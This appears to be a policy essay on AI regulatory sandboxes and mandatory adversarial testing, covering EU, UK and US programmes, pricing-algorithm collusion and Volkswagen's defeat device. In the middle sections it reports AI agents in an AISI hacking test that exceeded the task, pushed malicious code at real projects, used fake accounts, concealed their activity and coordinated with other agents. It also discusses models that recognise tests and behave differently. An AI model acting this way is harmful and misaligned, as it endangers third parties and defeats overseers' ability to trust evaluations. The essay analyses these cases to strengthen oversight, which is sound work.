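Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests outside a sandbox, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The company must submit a test plan to the authority, which can approve it by not replying within 30 days. A test may last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It can reverse the rejection of a job application much more easily than it can remove an agent that has copied itself to another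 company's server.

Retail pricing is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so a shop can test a pricing program on its customers without following Articles 60 and 61. The shop would gain little from a sandbox's protection against fines under the Act, because its main legal risk is under competition law. It would get relief from competition fines only if the competition authority joined the trial.

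### Live testing in Britain and waivers in America

The FCA now runs a separate programme for AI, called AI Live Testing. According to the *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the regulator and the firm first discuss the system and its risks, then check the firm's plans for testing and monitoring. The firm then uses the system with real customers, and both sides assess the results. The FCA does not certify the system, but it can give individual guidance or waive some requirements, and it can end a firm's participation at any time.

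Eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, joined the second group in April 2026 and are testing uses such as explaining credit scores and letting AI agents make payments. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. In October it used lessons from the programme in *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. This guidance helps firms outside the trials but does not show whether the trials detected or prevented any harm.

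American programmes put more weight on relief from existing rules.

| Programme | Relief offered | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA AI Live Testing | Guidance and possible waivers | About six months per group | Second group finishing, evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Utah's AI Learning Laboratory | Negotiated, for example lower fines or time to correct a breach | 12 months, renewable once | Running since 2024 |
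| Texas's sandbox | No state penalties for breaking waived rules | Up to 36 months | Law in force since January 2026, no results known |
| Proposed federal SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Introduced in September 2025, not known to have passed |

Utah signed its first sandbox agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health app for teenagers. Three months later the state passed a law on mental-health chatbots that restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. The state's AI office had studied the subject beforehand, but the law passed too soon for results from the trial to have influenced it much. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews common prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software renews them without review.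 This limits early harm, though a rare mistake could easily not appear in 250 cases. No independent evaluation of either trial is known.

Texas requires participants to report every three months on how their systems perform and what consumers think of them. The state cannot waive its core bans, such as those on systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would go furthest. A company would ask the White House science office for a waiver, and the agency responsible for the rule would normally have 90 days to decide. If the agency did not reply, the office could assume the agency had no objection, and it could overrule a refusal on appeal. The agency that understands a rule best might therefore have the least say over its suspension. A waiver could last ten years, which looks more like a permanent exemption than an experiment. Companies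 would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

### What one shop's trial would miss

A live trial suits harms that show up quickly and that one company's system can cause on its own, such as unsuitable sales by the insurer's chatbot. Randomly assigning customers to the chatbot or to human staff would also show whether the chatbot caused those sales or whether its customers would have bought the same policies anyway. A live trial also has an advantage over a laboratory test for models that can recognise a test, because the customers and the work are real.

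Collusion between pricing programs is hard to detect in a sandbox. A shop that tested a Q-learning program like those of Calvano and colleagues for six months, changing its price every hour, would make about 4,400 pricing decisions. At the exploration rate those researchers studied most closely, the program would still be choosing prices at random about 98% of the time when the trial ended. The shop could train the program in a simulation first, but the program would learn to respond to a simulated rival, and trained programs collude much less at first with an unfamiliar rival.

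Language models learn fast enough to be tested in a six-month trial, but the result depends on which program they compete against. The DeepSeek model that Keppo and colleagues tested barely overcharged when competing with a trained Q-learning program, but charged much more when competing with a copy of itself. A sandbox that tested the model only against a Q-learning program might therefore find almost no overcharging. If the rival later switched to the same model, customers could pay much more even though the approved product had not changed.

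A six-month trial at one of the German petrol stations would probably have shown no rise in margins, because margins rose only where two neighbouring stations had both adopted the software, and only after about a year.

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records a similar concern about other AI systems. Respondents said that developers often evaluate models one at a time, although firms increasingly link them together. They wanted tests to cover the interactions between models too.

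A regulator could instead recruit every petrol station in some randomly chosen towns and compare prices there with prices in other towns for 18 months. This would give far better evidence than a trial at one station, but customers might pay higher prices. If the normal margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase like the one in Germany would add about €1.12 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. The regulator could require refunds and stop the experiment if margins rose too far. It would also have to recruit each station separately, because competitors who met to plan a joint trial of their pricing software might form an ordinary cartel.

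### A collusion incubator

Ezrachi and Stucke proposed a *collusion incubator*, a safer way to study interacting programs. A competition authority would run pricing programs against one another in a simulated market and change the conditions one at a time. It might add a seller, delay the information each program receives about its rivals, or limit how often prices can change. The authority could then see which conditions make collusion likely and which remedies disrupt it, without real customers being overcharged.

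An incubator would need much more than the academic experiments did for its results to apply to a particular market. The authority would have to obtain working copies of the programs competitors use, including what those programs have learned. It would also need sales and cost records to make the simulated customers respond to prices as real ones do. Before trusting the simulation, the authority should check whether it can predict something already known, such as how rivals reacted to a past price cut.

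Companies whose programs collude are unlikely to volunteer, so the authority would need legal power to demand the software. Since January 2025 Britain's CMA has been able to order certain very large digital companies to run tests, but that power doesn't cover ordinary shops. Competitors also must not see each other's code. The FCA's AI Live Testing is a possible model for preventing this. Its outside technical consultants sign confidentiality agreements and work only on the regulator's computers.

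The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten pricing products can form 55 pairs and 220 groups of three, counting those in which shops use the same product. At the scale of Fish and colleagues' experiments, testing each pair would take 12,600 pricing decisions, and testing all 55 would take almost 700,000, under just one set of market conditions. The authority should therefore begin with products that compete in markets where prices already look suspicious.

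An incubator's results are still laboratory demonstrations, so they could justify investigating particular shops but not fining them. The authority should also be careful about what it publishes, because a list of the products that produced the highest prices would help a shop that wanted to collude without talking to its rivals as much as it would help investigators.

### Capture, small numbers and unpublished results

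Critics worry that sandboxes bring regulators too close to the companies they supervise. An official who spends six months helping a firm design its test may find it hard to reject the product. Investors and customers may also treat acceptance into a sandbox as official approval. Supporters reply that regulators cannot write sensible rules for technology they have never examined, and that firms will hide problems if every conversation could lead to a penalty. Respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted AI Live Testing kept separate from ordinary supervision for much the same reason. But supervisors need to know if a trial reveals serious harm, so complete separation would be a mistake. A better safeguard is to have officials who did not work on the trial decide whether the product may go on sale.

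Sandboxes admit few companies. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants by July 2019, and each group in AI Live Testing has fewer than ten firms. The volunteers are probably more careful than the average company, so a good result may be weak evidence about the rest of the market. The spillovers that Hellmann and colleagues found show that a small programme can still affect an industry, but they concern investment, not safety. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that one sandbox will not resolve the many uncertainties in the Act, and recommends opening and closing several as needs change.

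Regulators would learn more from additional sandboxes only if they shared their findings. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a major coordination problem, because national authorities have considerable freedom in how they run their trials. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes, but Divissenko (2026) notes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that they would not be binding. If one country counts complaints and another measures financial losses, regulators will struggle to combine the results even if both publish them.

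*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the AI Act's continual experimentation makes regulation less stable. Companies do need to know which rules will apply when they invest, but a trial with a fixed end date need not change the law for anyone outside it. The criticism applies more to long waivers that regulators keep renewing.

The most serious objection is that companies may receive relief while the public learns nothing. When about 90% of firms that complete a test prepare to launch, the products may be good or the tests may be too easy, and the public needs the detailed results to tell which. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Regulators could instead offer relief only to companies that let them publish the test plan at the start and the main results at the end, with trade secrets removed. A company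 that reported a harmful result honestly would keep its protection from fines, so it would have less reason to hide one.

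## Mandatory adversarial testing

Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, so those with the most worrying products can stay out. A government could instead order every developer of a certain kind of system to carry out *adversarial testing*, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the system behave harmfully. It could require developers to run tests, to disclose any tests they have run, or to meet a standard before release. Developers that only have to test can ignore a bad result and sell the product anyway, while those that only have to disclose can test little and so have little to report. A release standard can keep a dangerous product off the market, but only if it relies on a good test.

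### Which rules impose which duty

Since January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required investment firms to test a trading program, away from their live systems, before first using it and before any substantial update. A firm's methods must ensure that the program "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. A person designated by senior management must approve the launch. The firm must also limit the program's orders and positions in advance, be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and review its programs every year.

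The regulation requires firms to test their programs and sets a standard for release, but each firm judges whether its own program meets that standard. The annual stress tests are more exact, requiring a firm to check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A program could pass those tests and still have learned to spoof, so the regulation also requires firms to monitor live trading for manipulation. Firms must record who changed the software, when and how. This suits programs that people edit, but a program that keeps learning can change its behaviour without anyone editing the code.

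Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test models adversarially with state-of-the-art methods and to document the testing. It sets no failure rate above which a developer must hold a model back. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to set their own standard for release by deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. They agree to test for dangers that include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, and to report the results to the AI Office when they release a model. They also agree to bring in independent testers, unless a similar model has already proved safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

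California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to follow their own published plans for assessing catastrophic risk and to state in their public summaries how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act originally went further and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped the ban when it amended the law.

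Britain has no comparable duty. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Country News reports. AISI can publish what it finds, but it cannot make a company submit a model or delay a release.

| Rule or programme | Must the developer test? | Who sees the results? | Standard for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation | Yes | The firm, and regulators that ask | Yes, and the firm judges its own program |
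| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office, on request | No fixed standard |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | The AI Office | Each company sets its own |
| California's SB 53 | Only as its own plan requires | The public, in summary | None |
| AISI testing in Britain | No | AISI and the developer, and the public if AISI publishes | None |

### What AISI found in July 2026

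Voluntary testing has nevertheless produced some of the most important evidence about AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

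In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was the attempt, described earlier, to get malicious code into a real software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

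Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer, partly because the test ran without the filters that the public version has. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

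The runs also influenced one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Nine failures in 43 runs are therefore weaker evidence about the failure rate than nine failures in 43 independent trials would be.

### Building a sound test

AISI's researchers then built a larger and safer test of the same behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the results for eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Their work shows most of the steps a legal testing duty would need to cover.

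A tester has to start by naming the harm precisely, because a developer that tests for something as vague as "unsafe behaviour" can decide afterwards what counts. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for attempts to deliver malicious code to people unconnected to the task. They also counted earlier stages, such as researching a target or creating a fake identity, so that the results would include near misses.

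The test setting should resemble real use. In one study, researchers wrote 100 scenarios that each gave the model a hacking challenge, a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. Agents on long tasks often work from such summaries. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing the agents did reached a real computer.

Asking a model how it would behave is much easier, but the answer can be wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers recreated the moment before the real attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When it resumed the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.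 Five other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. A developer that only asked questions might have passed all six models.

Testers also have to try hard to elicit the behaviour, since a model that behaves well on easy tasks may behave badly after hours of failure. They should record how hard they tried, as with the periodic reports on deception suggested earlier.

The next step is to measure how often the behaviour occurs. These were the results in the 100 scenarios:

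| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
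| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column helps readers judge whether a test result will carry over to use. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to make the attack work. Its clean result might not last if a customer gave it an easier opportunity, and it is a poor basis for trusting a more capable successor. Because written reasoning can be unreliable, this difference justifies further tests but doesn't establish either model's motives.

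Whoever decides on release should consider the product as sold, with its filters on, and the damage that one failure could do. A 1% chance of trying to plant malicious code is intolerable in an agent with free access to the internet, but matters less in a chatbot that can only write text. The developer or regulator should set the acceptable failure rate before anyone sees the results, because otherwise a company with a launch date is likely to accept whatever rate it measured.

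### What a clean result proves

A test without failures does not prove that a system never fails. If the system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. A system that fails more often than that would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If people run the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would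 take three million clean trials.

The trials have to be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by running each of 30 scenarios 100 times. But if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, she has in effect run only 30 independent trials, and a model that passed them all could still fail in up to 10% of scenarios. By the same reasoning, a model that passed all 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote could still fail in about 3% of scenarios of that kind.

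The tester also has to notice the failures. If she catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.2%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily testers can miss a failure. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three real break-ins by its models. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August a fourth break-in, from January, was found among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

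Running more trials does not help if the test differs from real use in a way that matters. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks the system will meet. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve a situation that the testers never thought of, and the system fails in half of them. It would fail about 5,000 times in a million real tasks, but even ten million trials without that situation would not reveal those failures. The rule is even less reliable if the system can recognise a test and behave differently.

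### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen sold diesel cars designed to pollute less in tests than on the road. American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The cars' software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

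Volkswagen's diesel cars passed every official emissions test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made on the road with portable equipment, and one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A BMW tested with the same equipment mostly stayed within the limit, so harsh road conditions alone did not explain the Volkswagen's result. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that lowered emissions during official tests, and in 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States.

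More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected when a car was being tested. Europe responded by adding a road test, which new car models have had to pass since September 2017. American law already banned "defeat devices" that weaken emissions controls in normal driving, and prosecutors could show that engineers had built one deliberately. A learning system might come to behave better in tests than in use without anyone intending it, so a ban on deliberate cheating would not be enough. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that its test results hold in use, whether or not anyone intended a difference.

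### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The weakest models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use about 76% of the time, and the best model did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

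The result depends partly on which records researchers choose. Models from every developer rated real conversations with Anthropic's models as more like real use than those with other models, so an unbalanced collection could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can do when asked, and a model might recognise a test without behaving differently.

There is evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which altering the internal activity linked to this recognition changed how models behaved on safety tests. They also report that the rate at which one Anthropic model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they suspected a test, but points out that a model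 may notice one without writing it down. Written reasoning therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests.

A model that recognises it is being tested may act more carefully than it would in use because it thinks its developer is checking its behaviour, which hides a danger. It may also act more recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may overestimate the rate on real tasks.

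Anthropic's newer models raise the opposite doubt. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend). The later models considered this much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Until the explanation is settled, a regulator should not treat Opus 5.5's 0% score as proof that the problem is solved.

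The nearest equivalent of a road test is to check what systems do in real use, for example by monitoring agents at work and comparing their failure rate with the rate in tests. Testers can also build scenarios from records of real tasks, or repeat the experiments on internal activity for each new model to see whether it still behaves well when it is less able to recognise a test. Outside testers can run these experiments only if the developer gives them access to the model's inner workings, which most current laws do not require.

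### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside body can also check a company's argument that its model is safe. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own.

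Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

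If a regulator concludes that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, it should treat that conclusion as temporary. The developer has to make the case again whenever a new model might have that ability. A yearly review, as in the trading regulation, would be too slow for companies that release several models a year.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In November METR published a study based on much wider access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from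 the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. A regulator with access to the full evidence could check much of what the public now has to take on trust.

### Who should test, and who should pay

Developers have the best access to their systems, but they also have the most to gain when tests find no problems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

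SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI laboratories. METR disclosed those ties itself. Gyges' most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A law could remedy that by giving approved testers rights to access and to publish. Finding testers without ties to the industry would be harder, because few people have the necessary skills and most of them have worked in or near the same companies.

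A government laboratory such as AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation and can make mistakes, as AISI did in July. The best arrangement is probably for developers to run most tests and for a public body to repeat a sample of them, without announcing in advance which ones.

Developers should pay for testing, since they profit from the product, but they should not choose the testers or pay them directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues showed why in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely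 to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire testers.

The supplier of pricing software should pay for testing it. A small shop could hardly afford the experiments or the regret audits described earlier, and shops that rent the same program don't each need a separate test of it.

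### When the test does the damage

A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will also create more opportunities for accidents. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by one outside partner. The partner's environment was supposed to be sealed, but a mistake left it connected to the internet, and the models had been told it was a simulation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now requires of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. They must confirm that the challenge is solvable, since agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for other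 routes. The instructions must state what is off limits, and a monitor must be able to stop a run that crosses those limits. AISI has adopted similar changes, including monitoring during each run and requiring staff to justify any internet access.

These precautions can change what a test measures. Telling an agent not to deceive anyone shows whether it obeys, but not how it behaves when a customer gives no such instruction. Testers can run the challenge with and without the instruction, and confine the version without it to a full simulation. But a model may recognise a simulation more easily, so the results of the safest test can also be the least convincing.

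An AI developer could gather the missing evidence by following the example of the trading regulation. It could release an agent to a few customers, as in a sandbox, with similar limits set in advance, and widen access only if the agent's failure rate matches the rate in tests.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when testing stops. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents. If the law required such tests before release, a pause would either delay the product or force the regulator to grant an exemption. Delay is the better default, because an exemption would let a company release a model that its testers had just found too dangerous to test.

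The law should also settle who compensates people harmed by a test. Under the trading regulation, a firm keeps full responsibility for testing even when it uses a supplier's test environment. The same rule would give AI developers a strong reason to check their partners' security. When a public body designs and runs the test, as AISI did in July, the government should pay for any harm its own mistakes cause.
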